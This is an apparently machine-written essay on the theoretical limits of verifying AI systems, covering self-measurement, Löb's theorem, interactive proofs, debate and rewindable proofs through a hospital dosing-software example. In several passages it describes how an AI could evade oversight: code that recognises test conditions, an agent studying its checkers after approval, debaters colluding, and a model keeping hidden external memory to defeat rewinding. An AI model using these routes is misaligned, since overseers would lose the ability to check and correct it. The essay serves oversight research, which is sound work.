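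Ashby and Roger Conant also argued in a 1970 paper that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. They drew the corollary that a brain, to regulate successfully for survival, must learn by forming models of its environment. The theorem supports Gumbau Mezquita's premise that a supervisor has to represent everything the system can do less than it may seem to, because "model" has a very weak meaning in it. Among the regulators that make the outcome as predictable as possible, the simplest ones always respond in the same way to the same state of the system. The model is just this rule that assigns a response to each state, and it may assign the same response to a million states, or to all of them, as it does for a reviewer who rejects everything.

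### A verifier inside the system

The nightly self-test is part of the software it checks. Breuer (1995) proved in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* that an observer cannot distinguish all present states of a system that contains the observer. The result holds for classical and quantum systems, whether they evolve deterministically or by chance.

In the classical case, the self-test has to record whatever it finds in its own part of the memory. It therefore cannot distinguish two states of the whole pump that are identical in that part and differ elsewhere, because its record is the same in both. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) states the theorem in this form and adds that at least one such pair exists in every non-trivial case, because the observer has fewer degrees of freedom than the whole. This argument resembles the counting argument, but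 it also works when both the observer and the whole have infinitely many states.

Breuer's theorem guarantees that the self-test cannot distinguish some pair of states, but the two may differ only in the brightness of the display. The theorem also applies only when the observer is part of the system being observed. A technician with a separate computer can read the pump's whole memory, including the part the self-test uses. The theorem then applies to the pump, the technician and the computer taken together, but checking a dose doesn't require a complete description of all three.

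A self-test may also change what it measures. Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, shows that self-measurement must sometimes fail if every measurement changes the value it measures. In classical physics, he notes, one could in principle make the disturbance arbitrarily small, while in quantum physics the observer and the object must exchange at least one quantum of action. In software, a routine that counts the free bytes in memory and stores the result there makes its own count out of date by using some of those bytes. The programmer can correct for this by subtracting the bytes that the result will occupy. Similarly, the sentence "This sentence has thirty-one letters" is true because its writer chose a number that is still right when its own letters are counted.

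Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938 sets a limit on such corrections. For any computable function f that rewrites every program as a program, at least one program e computes the same function as its rewritten version, f(e).

Svozil uses the theorem to construct a program that outputs its own complete description. For each number y it is easy to write a program that ignores its input and outputs y. Let f(y) be the number of that program. By Kleene's theorem there is an e for which programs e and f(e) do the same thing, and since f(e) outputs e, so does e. Programmers call such a program a quine. The following instruction works in the same way:

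> Print the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

An instruction can be written so that anyone who follows it prints exactly that instruction. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the theorem behind such instructions also underlies John von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton, a machine that builds a copy of itself from a description.

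A program can also do more with its description than print it. The self-test, though smaller than the whole, could obtain the full text of the dosing software, including the self-test's own code, and check that the line that limits the dose is still there. This is consistent with Breuer's result, because a program's text stays fixed while its memory changes from moment to moment. A routine can have a complete description of the code without being able to distinguish every state in which the code might be running.

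Svozil adds that even a program with a complete description of itself cannot predict everything it will do, because of the halting problem. A more practical worry is that whatever damages the pump's dosing software may also damage the self-test, so that it reports no fault. The hospital can instead compare the installed code with an approved copy on another machine. The same worry applies to a language model's reports about itself, which may not be independent of the faults they are meant to reveal.

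### A verifier and a system that affect each other

When an AI system learns from a reviewer's verdicts, information flows in both directions. Svozil points out in *Physical Unknowables* that the distinction between observer and object is purely conventional in such cases. The reviewer tries to predict what the AI system will do, and the AI system may be just as able to predict the reviewer.

*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) develops a theory of what someone can know about a world that contains them. It represents anyone who observes, predicts or remembers as an "inference device". Let U be the set of all possible histories of the world. A device is a pair of functions on U. The setup X(u) records how the device is prepared in history u, including the question it considers, and the conclusion Y(u) is its answer, either yes or no. Let Γ(u) be some fact about history u, such as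 tomorrow's weather. The device infers Γ if, for every possible value γ, it has a setup for which its answer to "Is Γ equal to γ?" is correct in every history compatible with that setup.

This definition is easy to satisfy, since even a device that is right by accident meets it. Still, no device can infer every fact. A device asked "Will your answer to this question be no?" will be wrong whether it answers yes or no. More computing power does not help, and neither does putting the correct answer into the device beforehand.

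A badly designed review can create the same problem. Suppose the hospital asks its reviewer to predict whether the pump will give an overdose next month, and installs the new code only if the reviewer predicts that it will not. The old code is safe and the new code is faulty. If the reviewer predicts no overdose, the hospital installs the new code and an overdose follows. If the reviewer predicts an overdose, the hospital keeps the old code and none occurs. Even a skilled reviewer will be wrong either way. The hospital can avoid this by asking whether the new code would give an overdose if installed. That answer does not depend on the verdict, so the reviewer can get it right.

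Adding supervisors does not produce a verifier that can infer everything. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, considers a team of devices in which each can answer questions the others cannot, and an overseer decides which one should answer. The team and its overseer together form another device, so there is some question about their joint answer that they cannot answer, though a separate device may be able to.

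A prediction can be correct even if it influences what it predicts. Wolpert rejects an earlier claim to the contrary, citing adaptive control theory, which deals with controllers that adjust to the system they control. Suppose 100 pump alarms would occur tomorrow without intervention, and staff prevent one alarm for each alarm in the forecast. A forecast of 50 is then correct because staff prevent the other 50. The overdose prediction fails because either answer the reviewer gives brings about its opposite.

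Wolpert's theorem about pairs of devices applies more directly to oversight. Wolpert proves that two devices cannot infer each other if they are distinguishable, meaning that how one is prepared never restricts how the other can be prepared. Suppose the reviewer and the AI system could each always correctly answer questions about the other's answer, and we ask the reviewer "Will the AI system answer yes?" while asking the AI system "Will the reviewer answer no?" The reviewer is right only if the two answers match, and the AI system is right only if they differ, so one of them must be wrong.

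In any group of mutually distinguishable devices, at most one can infer all the others. The theorem does not determine which one, and it need not be the most capable. The order of events often matters more than capability. The hospital's reviewer receives finished code that can no longer change in response to the review. The reviewer can also choose which lines to read by rolling dice, so the AI system cannot know the choice in advance. The reviewer would still read only 4 per cent of the lines, but the AI system could not be sure that a fault would go unread, wherever it was hidden. An AI agent that keeps running after approval may have the advantage, because it can observe how people are checking it and then choose what to do.

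Both theorems concern guaranteed correctness. Wolpert also has a probabilistic result about the product of two devices' error probabilities, so tolerating some error does not remove every constraint on what the devices can infer about each other. But he grants that his limits, though unavoidable, are often irrelevant because people usually want to know particular facts, not everything. For any single fact that can vary, some possible device can infer it.

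### A verifier outside the system

When the hospital tests the software on a spare pump, the verifier is outside the software and need not compete with it, so the theorems about self-measurement and mutual prediction do not prevent this verification. An outside verifier can also use a richer language than the system does, which matters because of a theorem by Alfred Tarski.

Tarski proved that a consistent formal language able to express ordinary arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it would contain a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true", which would be true if and only if it were not true. In a letter that Svozil quotes in both papers, Kurt Gödel called this the true reason formal systems containing arithmetic have undecidable propositions. A richer language can define truth for the original one, but not for itself.

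A verifier confined to the system's own language therefore cannot state the general claim that everything the system asserts in that language is true. An outside verifier can state the claim, but that does not provide a way to check it. The hospital's claim, "Every dose is at most 5 milligrams," is much narrower. It does not mention truth in general, and a verifier can state and check it in the language the software uses to compute the dose.

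*Biological arrow of time* (2024) quotes Alan Turing's remark that Gödel's theorem shows that every system of logic is incomplete, but also indicates how to get a more complete system from it. The simplest way is to add an axiom that the original system is consistent. The new system can then prove that the dosing program that searches the original one for contradictions is safe. But the new system is also incomplete, and people need a reason from outside the original system to accept the new axiom.

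Bulin (2025), in *Systemic Constraints of Undecidability*, claims that undecidability spreads through a system's structure, so that any subsystem that functionally participates in an undecidable system's computation becomes undecidable too. He concludes that nobody can fully resolve or even approximate such a system's behaviour by modelling its parts. If this were right, it would be a serious objection to checking a single line that limits the dose, which is part of a much larger system.

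His theorem concerns a system A with a subsystem B. Let f_A(x) be the output of A on input x, and f_B(x) the output of B. Suppose that on a suitable set of inputs

f_A(x) = z(f_B(x), ψ(x)),

where z and ψ are computable functions. If no algorithm computes f_A on those inputs, then no algorithm computes f_B. The proof is short. If f_B were computable, one could compute f_B(x) and ψ(x), apply z to the results and so compute f_A(x), which is impossible.

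The theorem is correct, but it follows directly from the fact that combining computable functions gives a computable function. Bulin denies that it just restates this fact, although his proof uses nothing else. The assumption about z and ψ is also very strong, because it makes everything in A except B computable, so B is the only possible source of the undecidability. The theorem does not show that undecidability spreads to any other part.

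The broader claim has a simple counterexample. Let A answer yes if either program number x halts or x is odd, but not both. No algorithm computes A's answers, because anyone who knew them could work out whether program x halts by checking whether x is odd. A needs the component that tests for oddness, but that component only has to check the last digit. In Bulin's appendix, a subsystem is functionally necessary if no computable function of ψ(x) alone gives f_A(x). This condition adds nothing, since a computable function of ψ(x) could never give the answers of an undecidable system.

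The theorem also implies that an ordinary checking program cannot be a subsystem of the kind it describes, because such a verifier would have to do something no algorithm can do. A pump, however, can run its program without answering undecidable questions about it. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) likewise argues that undecidable statements in physical theories limit what people can know without limiting what the universe can compute, unless nature has to solve undecidable problems to get from one state to the next.

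Unsolvability does pass from a part to the whole. In *Physical Unknowables*, Svozil explains that a physical system containing a universal computer, one that can run any program, inherits the computer's unsolvable problems, because the computer's behaviour is part of the system's. If a hospital's computer had unlimited memory, no algorithm could answer every question about the hospital's future. But the line of code that limits the dose would be no harder to check.

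### Trusting a successor that reasons in the same system

Some proposals let an AI system improve itself by building a more capable successor. The system then has to verify a successor that may surpass it in everything except logical strength, where the two may be equal. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described an obstacle to such verification in 2013, based on a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955.

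Let F be a formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and write □P for "F proves P". Together, the sentences □P → P, for every sentence P, express that F is right about whatever it proves. Löb's theorem is that F proves □P → P only if it already proves P. If P is the false statement 0 = 1, this gives Gödel's result that F cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent.

The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself. Suppose F proves □P → P, and choose L so that F proves that L is equivalent to □L → P.

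1. F proves that if □L, then □(□L → P), because L and □L → P are equivalent.
2. F proves that if □L, then □□L, because F can confirm that a proof is valid.
3. From these two steps, F proves □L → □P.
4. Since F also proves □P → P, it proves □L → P.
5. This is equivalent to L, so F proves L. It therefore also proves □L, and step 4 then gives P.

Suppose an agent acts only if it can prove in F that the action is safe, and it wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule. The agent can prove that any action b the successor takes will have a proof of safety in F. To conclude that b is safe, it also needs the statement "if F proves that b is safe, then b is safe". By Löb's theorem, it can prove this statement only for actions it can already prove safe. It would therefore have to examine the successor's possible actions one by one in advance, which defeats much of the purpose of building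 a successor that can find better ones. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this inability to trust a successor's proofs the Löbian obstacle. An agent "tiles" if it can approve successors of its own design, like a pattern that repeats across a floor.

An agent can get around the obstacle by giving each successor a weaker system. Let F₁ be F with the added assumption that everything F proves is true, let F₂ add the same assumption about F₁, and so on. An agent that uses F₁₀ can trust a successor that uses F₉, which can trust one that uses F₈. After ten replacements, the last successor uses F and cannot approve another agent that uses F. A longer chain postpones the problem, but each successor can still prove less than its predecessor.

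Another approach gives up the demand for proof. Stuart Armstrong noted that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though he did not show that such agents tile. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic positive results for agents that maximise expected utility, meaning they choose the option with the best probability-weighted average outcome. The paper studies several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before making its observations. The results rest on conditions for idealised agents, and someone would still have to show that a trained AI system satisfies them.

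*Seeking Collaborators*, which describes a research project on tiling, restates the problem as when one intelligence can trust another. A commenter on the post suggests studying AI systems whose learning algorithm keeps a fixed "meta level" while the AI it produces becomes very powerful. This might make it easier to argue that the AI will end up with desirable properties, but it would exclude systems that improve themselves without restriction.

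A proof checker that the updates cannot change also avoids the obstacle, because it never has to prove in F that all future proofs in F will be right. People still have to trust F, but they can base that trust on reasons that F cannot prove, such as its long use in mathematics. Löb's theorem therefore obstructs an AI system that has to justify its successors within its own formal system, but it does not prevent people outside that system from checking them.

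### From position to a dangerous dose

We can conclude from a verifier's position alone that a self-test will confuse some pair of states, and that a reviewer and an AI system cannot both be guaranteed to predict each other. But neither result shows that a verifier's position prevents it from checking a dose. To show that, we have to find two situations that look the same to the verifier but differ in whether the dose is safe. The two versions of the pump's software were such a pair for a reviewer who saw only the submitted code.

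A wrong weight in a patient's record can create another pair of cases that look the same to a reviewer. If the record lists a child's weight as 20 kilograms, a reviewer who sees only the record and the code cannot tell whether the child weighs 20 kilograms or 12, and the same dose may be dangerous for a child who weighs 12. Weighing the child on a bedside scale would remove this limit.

A dangerous program could look safe when tested on a spare pump if it can tell a test from real use, for instance because test patients have unusual record numbers. Giving the test patients ordinary numbers would remove that clue, but the program might find another. Anyone who claims that outside testing cannot work in principle has to show that some such clue will remain whatever the hospital does, and this does not follow from the system being part of the hospital.

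Sometimes the AI system that wrote the code has the information the reviewer lacks, for instance that a second version of the pump's software exists and mishandles rounded values. The reviewer could ask the system, but would then need a way to use the answer without trusting it.

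## Using the system's help: how a weak verifier can check a stronger prover

The AI system that wrote the hospital's 10,000 lines could also answer questions about them, point out risky passages or write a proof. Whether a reviewer can use this help without trusting the system depends on how much work the help takes to check. AI safety researchers disagree about whether checking work is generally easier than producing it.

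### Is checking easier than producing?

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people could not inspect the output of a far more capable AI system and tell whether its consequences would be good. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that in almost every field of research and development, checking a result is much easier than producing it. Many everyday examples support Christiano. Wei notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* that a sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to check, and that a team of engineers needs years to write the code for a website like Instagram, while checking whether the site works is quick.

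John Wentworth, also an alignment researcher, objected that checking can be harder than producing. Anyone can write a program that halts, but no algorithm can tell whether any given program halts (the halting problem). Multiplying two large primes is easy, but nobody knows a fast way to tell whether a large number is the product of exactly two primes. Even the website is only partly easy to check, because a visitor can see that the pages load but not that the site has no security holes.

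Christiano replied that a checker does not have to accept hard cases. If it is unclear whether a submitted program halts, the checker can ask for a simpler one. The producer can also supply evidence, such as the two prime factors of a number. The checker then only has to multiply the factors and test whether each is prime, which computers can do quickly.

Security holes are a harder case. Wentworth argued that checking becomes difficult when an adversary may have hidden a flaw, because the checker has to consider every input and the adversary needs only one. Christiano answered that even if a hole is very hard to find, confirming it is usually easy once someone has pointed it out, so people can use AI systems to look for flaws. Jan Leike makes the same argument in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. If one language model writes an entire code base and another points out possible bugs,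 a person can judge each reported bug much more easily than they could have found it.

This works only if the second model can find the flaws and reports them. If it reports nothing, the reviewer does not know whether the code is sound. Wentworth also noted that some flaws may be hard to confirm even after someone points them out. People would mostly fail to notice such flaws, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that they are rare.

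Part of the disagreement is about two kinds of claim. If some patient record makes the dosing code give an overdose, that record is a short proof that the code is unsafe. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that are easy to check. But the hospital wants to establish that no record produces an overdose, and no single record can prove that. A short written proof may exist, as it did for the line of code that limits the dose, but for other code the proof may be too long to read. A verifier who can question the system may be able to establish the claim even without a short proof.

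### Interactive proofs and the sum-check protocol

Theorists have studied such questioning since 1985 under the name of interactive proofs. In the definition that Chen and colleagues use, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier that a statement is true. The verifier has limited time but can make random choices. They exchange messages in rounds, and then the verifier accepts or rejects. An interactive proof must meet two conditions:

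- Completeness: if the statement is true, an honest prover can make the verifier accept with probability 1.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, the verifier accepts with probability at most δ, whatever the prover does.

The verifier can make δ smaller by repeating the conversation with new random choices and accepting only if every run succeeds. If δ is one third, seven runs reduce it to one in 2,187.

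The sum-check protocol shows how random questions can make up for a verifier's lack of computing power. It lets the verifier check the sum of a polynomial's values over a huge number of inputs while evaluating the polynomial only once. The example below has only four inputs and uses arithmetic modulo 101, which keeps only the remainder after division by 101.

Let g(x, y) = x + y + 2xy. The prover claims that g sums to 6 over the four inputs where x and y are each 0 or 1. The claim is true, since the values are 0, 1, 1 and 4, but the verifier does not add them up.

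1. The prover sends 4X + 1, which should equal g(X, 0) + g(X, 1).
2. The verifier checks that the values of 4X + 1 at 0 and 1, which are 1 and 5, add up to 6. It then picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 3, and computes 4 × 3 + 1 = 13. The prover now has to show that g(3, 0) + g(3, 1) = 13.
3. The prover sends 3 + 7Y, which should equal g(3, Y).
4. The verifier checks that the values of 3 + 7Y at 0 and 1, which are 3 and 10, add up to 13. It then picks another random number, say 5, and computes 3 + 7 × 5 = 38.
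5. The verifier computes g(3, 5) = 3 + 5 + 30 = 38 itself. The two values match, so it accepts.

Suppose the prover instead claims that the sum is 7. It cannot send 4X + 1, because the values at 0 and 1 would add up to 6, so it might send 5X + 1. Two different lines meet in at most one point, and these two meet at X = 0. If the verifier picks 3, the false line gives 16 where the true one gives 13, and the prover has to send another false line to defend the 16. The verifier catches the lie in the final check unless it has picked a point where a false line gives the right value, which happens with probability at most 2/101, or about 2 per cent. Using a larger prime in place of 101 makes this probability as small as the verifier likes.

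With 40 variables there would be more than a trillion inputs, but the verifier would need only 40 rounds and one value of g.

Sum-check can also deal with claims about every input. One can translate a logical condition into a polynomial by writing "not a" as 1 − a and "a and b" as ab. If a condition is true of exactly the records that produce an overdose, its polynomial is 1 for those records and 0 for all others. The claim that no record produces an overdose then becomes the claim that the sum is 0. (The prime has to be larger than the number of records, since otherwise 101 overdoses would also leave a remainder of 0.)

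Adi Shamir extended this method to prove IP = PSPACE, which means that the problems with interactive proofs a polynomial-time verifier can check are exactly those solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The theorem puts no limit on the honest prover's running time, which could be impractically long. Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum later constructed doubly efficient proofs, in which the honest prover needs only polynomial time and the verifier needs little more time than it takes to read the input. The verifier is this fast for computations that take few steps when many processors work in parallel.

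These theorems show that a difference in computing power is not in itself a structural limit on verification. In a sum-check, even a prover with unlimited power cannot reliably deceive a verifier that can compute the last value of g.

### A human judge in the calculation

That last value was g(3, 5), although x and y stood for yes-or-no inputs. A formula has a value at (3, 5), but a human judge cannot say what the answer is for those inputs. Suppose g(x, y) is a pharmacist's verdict on a dose, where x is 1 if the patient has kidney disease and y is 1 if the patient is a child. The pharmacist can give a verdict for each of the four combinations, but no patient has x = 3 and y = 5.

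One could try to fill in the missing value from the real ones. Exactly one polynomial agrees with the pharmacist's four verdicts and has degree at most one in each variable, and its value at (3, 5) is

8g(0, 0) − 10g(0, 1) − 12g(1, 0) + 15g(1, 1).

This calculation needs all four verdicts. If the question had 20 yes-or-no details, the calculation would need more than a million verdicts, and the verifier would have saved no work.

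Theorists model a source such as the pharmacist as an oracle, which people can question but not inspect. A proof method relativises if it still works when the computation, the prover and the verifier can all consult the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. The proof of IP = PSPACE does not relativise, because it needs values at points where the oracle has no answer.

Geoffrey Irving and Simon Marshall of the UK AI Security Institute proposed in 2025 that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety, because we can ask people questions but cannot write their judgment down as a formula. They offer this rule as a heuristic for cases where the verifier is something like a person. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) quotes it. The rule applies to the claim that each dose suits the patient, if a pharmacist has to decide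 that, but not to the claim that every dose is at most 5 milligrams, which depends only on the code.

The rule may also be too strict for human judges. An oracle can be any function, including one that gives random answers, while people's answers follow patterns. A protocol that used those patterns would not relativise but might still work.

Chen and colleagues give an example of how much a pattern can help. They suppose that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial and that the verifier can query it at any point, including points like (3, 5). The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes all the questions in the computation and another that encodes all the answers. The verifier then compares the two at a single random point, which requires only one question to the oracle. The protocol relies on cryptography, so it is secure only against provers with limited computing power. A database can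 be put into this polynomial form. Chen and colleagues see the result as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn, but they do not claim that human judgment is such an oracle.

### Why one prover is not enough for every computation

No protocol can do this for all oracles and all computations. In *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist*, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) prove that this is impossible even for arguments, which only have to be secure against provers with limited computing power. Their theorem concerns protocols in which the oracle gives random answers and the verifier does much less work than the computation itself. Chen and colleagues explain the underlying idea that the result of a computation can depend on every oracle answer being right.

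Suppose a computation gets one yes-or-no answer from a judge about each of 10,000 lines of code and outputs whether the number of yes answers is odd or even. The verifier can ask the judge about only 400 of the lines, but it can question the prover without limit. If the protocol is complete, an honest prover can convince the verifier of the true result.

If the judge's answer to one randomly chosen question changes, the true result is reversed, but a dishonest prover can behave exactly as the honest one did before the change. The verifier can detect the change only if it asks the judge that question, which happens with probability at most 4 per cent, so it accepts the wrong result with probability at least 96 per cent. Limiting the dishonest prover's computing power would not help, because it needs no more than the honest one.

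This limit is structural for a verifier who has one untrusted prover and can ask the judge only a small share of the questions. As with the two versions of the pump's software, the verifier sees the same thing in two cases that require opposite verdicts. To avoid the limit, we have to add a second prover or consider only computations whose result stays the same when a few answers change.

### Debate

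In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides which is right. In the example of the 10,000 questions, if one debater gives a false answer to one question, the other can point it out, and the judge then has to answer only that question.

They proved that debate lets a judge with polynomial time decide every problem in PSPACE, and this proof relativises. It uses statements in which "for every" and "there is" alternate, such as:

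> For every patient, there is a dose that is safe with every pump.

Debater A defends the statement and debater B attacks it. B names a patient, A names a dose, and B names a pump. The judge then decides whether that dose is safe for that patient with that pump. With 1,000 patients, 50 doses and 20 pumps, there are a million combinations, but the judge considers only one.

If the statement is true, A can name a dose that is safe with every pump for any patient B chooses. If it is false, B can name a patient for whom every dose is unsafe with some pump, wait for A to name a dose, and then name that pump. Statements of this form can express any problem in PSPACE, with more rounds if necessary. The judge only has to assess a real combination of patient, dose and pump, so a human can be the judge.

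The theorem assumes that the debater arguing for the truth argues as well as possible. Chen and colleagues object that this assumption may be unrealistic, because both systems need the right incentives and equal abilities, and one of them has to be truthful. Irving, Christiano and Amodei noted that the truthful side has the advantage only if lying is harder than refuting a lie.

If both systems are working to get a dangerous change accepted by the hospital, B can name a patient for whom the dose is safe, and the judge will wrongly accept the change. Developers can try to prevent this by rewarding only the winner, so that each system gains by exposing the other. But two copies of the same model may overlook the same flaw. And because real systems, unlike those in the theorem, have limited computing power, even a truthful debater may be unable to find the flaw in an obfuscated argument.

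### How much of a debate the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, study how much a judge has to read to decide a debate correctly. Their measure, debate query complexity, is the smallest number of bits of the input and the transcript that the judge must inspect. They represent a computation as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. If the circuit has s gates, the judge needs at most log₂ s + 3 bits:

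1. One debater, Alice, writes down the value of every gate.
2. The other debater, Bob, either accepts or names a gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs.
3. The judge reads the number of that gate, which takes log₂ s bits. It then reads the three values that Alice gave for the gate and its two inputs, and checks whether they fit together.

If Alice's final result is false, at least one gate has a wrong value, because correct gates with the true inputs would produce the true result. Bob can then name the first wrong gate. If all of Alice's values are correct, any gate Bob names will pass the check. For a circuit with a billion gates, log₂ s is about 30, so the judge reads about 33 bits. For a circuit a thousand times larger, the judge would read only ten more bits.

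In general, a judge cannot manage with much less. Suppose the judge reads k bits and uses each one to decide where to look next. Across all the values those bits could take, it can look at no more than 2ᵏ different places. If the right answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge must be able to look at any of them, so it has to read at least log₂ n bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that a number of bits proportional to log n is enough for every problem that debate can decide efficiently.

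These results limit only how much the judge reads. Alice still has to write a billion values, Bob has to find the wrong one, and the theory gives both of them unlimited computing power. The number of bits can also be a poor measure of human effort. A pharmacist's verdict is one bit, but reaching it may take an hour with the patient's file.

The judge would have little work to do on the hospital's rounding error. Bob could name a patient who needs 0.2 milligrams and uses the affected type of pump, and Alice would have to write out the calculation for that patient. Bob would then point to the step that turns 0.2 into 2, and the judge could reject the change within minutes, without reading the rest of the code. So debate can remove the budget limit here, but only if one of the AI systems finds the error and reports it.

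### Computations that tolerate some wrong answers

Chen and colleagues use only one prover, which need not be truthful, and restrict the computation instead. They call a computation ε-robust if its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. If a computation chooses later questions based on earlier answers, one wrong answer can change which questions it asks. The definition therefore counts an answer as wrong only if it is wrong for the question the computation actually asked.

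Suppose the AI system claims that a long calculation based on a million clinical judgments favours one dosing protocol over another. The hospital knows how the calculation works but cannot practically ask its doctors a million questions. If changing up to 1 per cent of the judgments would not change the result, a false result requires more than 10,000 false judgments. The hospital can look for them by asking its doctors to check a random sample.

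One of the protocols works as follows:

1. The prover carries out the calculation and lists every question and answer. It sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, which prevents it from changing the list later.
2. The prover convinces the verifier that the listed answers lead to the claimed result. This step needs no human judgment because the answers are now ordinary data, so existing proof systems can handle it.
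3. The verifier picks some entries at random. The prover reveals them, and the verifier puts the same questions to the doctors.

The prover has to send the fingerprint before it learns which entries the verifier will pick. Otherwise it could give true answers for those entries and false answers for the rest.

If at least a share ε of the answers is false, the probability that t random samples all miss the false ones is at most (1 − ε)ᵗ. With ε at 1 per cent, 300 samples catch a false answer with a probability of at least 95 per cent, and 688 samples raise this to at least 99.9 per cent, whether the list has a million entries or a billion. But if only one answer in a million has to be false, 300 samples catch it with a probability of only 0.03 per cent.

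The hospital's original problem is much closer to that last case. Suppose a computation checks each of the 10,000 lines and accepts the change only if every line is sound. If one line is faulty, a dishonest prover has to falsify only one result, and 300 samples have only a 3 per cent chance of catching it. The hospital could make the computation more robust by accepting a change when at least 99 per cent of its lines are sound, but it would then accept changes with up to 100 faulty lines.

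Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural assumption when the oracle is human judgment, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on every answer being right does not mean much. They suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, for instance by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer.

Redundancy protects against occasional mistakes, but it does not solve the hospital's problem with the faulty line. If 11 people judge each line, there are 110,000 answers, and the prover needs to falsify only six of them to hide one faulty line. That is a smaller share than one in 10,000. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic tasks are robust and how redundancy could make others so.

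Debate is more useful than sampling for checking a claim about every line, because an honest opponent can point to the one faulty line. Sampling is more useful when no AI system can be trusted and the result depends on broad agreement among many judgments.

The fingerprint works only if the prover lacks the computing power to find a second list with the same fingerprint. Chen and colleagues also give protocols without cryptography, which are secure against provers with unlimited computing power. In those protocols, the verifier's running time grows with the size and depth of the computation. If questions depend on earlier answers in several stages, the verifier also has to ask the oracle more questions.

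### Rewinding the model

Guan and colleagues avoid this trade-off by using the fact that the prover is an AI model, so its developers can save its complete state and restore it later. In a rewindable interactive proof, the verifier can return the prover to any earlier point in the conversation and continue from there.

This can replace the fingerprint. The prover prepares its list of a million questions and answers but does not send it, and the verifier saves the prover's state. The verifier then asks for entry 17, restores the saved state, asks for entry 90,210, restores the state again, and so on. The prover never remembers the earlier questions, so each answer can depend only on the saved state and the current question. The saved state therefore determines an answer to every possible question, just as if the prover had written out the whole list in advance. (If the prover makes random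 choices, the saved state has to include its source of random numbers.)

The method fails if the prover can keep any memory that the verifier does not restore. A model that can write to a file on another computer could record that the verifier asked for entry 17, read this note after the verifier restores the model's state, and adjust its later answers. An AI agent with internet access or a memory shared with other agents would have to work without them during the check.

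Each run of the protocol accepts a false result with probability at most one third, even if the prover has unlimited computing power. Seven runs would reduce that probability to at most one in 2,187. With ε at 1 per cent, each run needs 180 answers from the oracle, so seven runs need 1,260. The honest prover's work is roughly proportional to the size of the original computation.

The verifier also has to preprocess the computation by reading its whole description once and storing a representation of it, which takes time nearly proportional to the size of the computation. Circuits in general require some step like this, because two circuits that differ in a single gate can give different results. After that, the verifier's running time depends mainly on ε and the lengths of the input and output. The hospital could reuse the stored representation for many patients if it kept using the same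 calculation, but it would have to repeat the preprocessing whenever the calculation changed. Preprocessing takes computer time but does not require any human judgments.

Guan and colleagues see it as an advantage that the protocol needs no cryptography, since AI systems may find ways to break cryptographic assumptions. They cite recent results that AI discovered, still under review, that would weaken widely used elliptic-curve cryptography.

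Rewinding does not remove the need for robustness. In the example about whether the number of yes answers is odd or even, a dishonest prover could consistently misreport one answer. It would give the same false answer however often the verifier restored the prover's state, and the verifier would still have to ask the judge about that line to notice.

Guan and colleagues tested how many resources the protocol needs using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. Their oracle was a small classifier that guesses the digit from only six pixels of an image, and it was right for 59.4 per cent of random choices of pixels. The computation ran the classifier on many different sets of six pixels from one image and reported whether a majority of its guesses were a particular digit. They ran the protocol on 50 images and increased the number of sets from 256 to about 67 million.

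The verifier's median number of questions to the classifier stayed between 74 and 80 throughout because these computations were very robust, with a median ε of about 0.31. Each random question has about a 31 per cent chance of exposing a false result, so the chance that 76 questions all fail to expose it is less than one in a trillion. At the largest size, the verifier asked 840,000 times fewer questions than the computation itself.

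The savings in computer time were smaller. The verifier was slower than running the computation directly for fewer than about seven million sets of pixels, and at the largest size it took about an eighth as long. The prover took about 60 times as long as the computation. But the researchers had stored the classifier's answers in a table beforehand, so each answer took almost no time. If each answer required a person or a large model, the verifier would save time on much smaller computations.

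The experiment needed no preprocessing, because a majority vote has a simple, repetitive circuit that the verifier does not have to read in full. It therefore provides little evidence about how much work preprocessing would take for other computations. Guan and colleagues also chose images for which the computation was robust, and they did not count the work of saving and restoring the prover's state. For a large AI model, each restoration would require copying a lot of data.

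They also point out that the verifier did not need a prover for this task, because it could have estimated the majority itself by asking the classifier about a similar number of random sets. The protocol becomes useful when a computation processes the answers further or uses them to choose its next questions, as the calculation based on a million clinical judgments might. Nobody has yet tested it on such a task.

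In a separate experiment, Guan and colleagues measured how much time rewinding saves compared with cryptography. They took Flock, an existing system for proving that a computer has carried out a standard calculation correctly, and replaced its cryptographic commitments with rewinding. The prover became 1.8 to 2.1 times faster, partly because it no longer had to compute fingerprints and partly because the system could use a lower security setting. The lower setting was enough because a prover that the verifier controls gets only one attempt per run, whereas a cheating prover in the original Flock can keep trying in private until it gets lucky.

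All these protocols require a description of the computation, even if nobody can carry it out in practice. For the dosing software, the hospital would need a procedure specifying which questions to ask the pharmacists and how their answers determine whether the change is safe. Chen and colleagues list the case where no such description exists as an open problem. This case arises whenever people train an AI system to do something they do not know how to do themselves.

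## Pricing an honest argument: debate between systems with limited computing power

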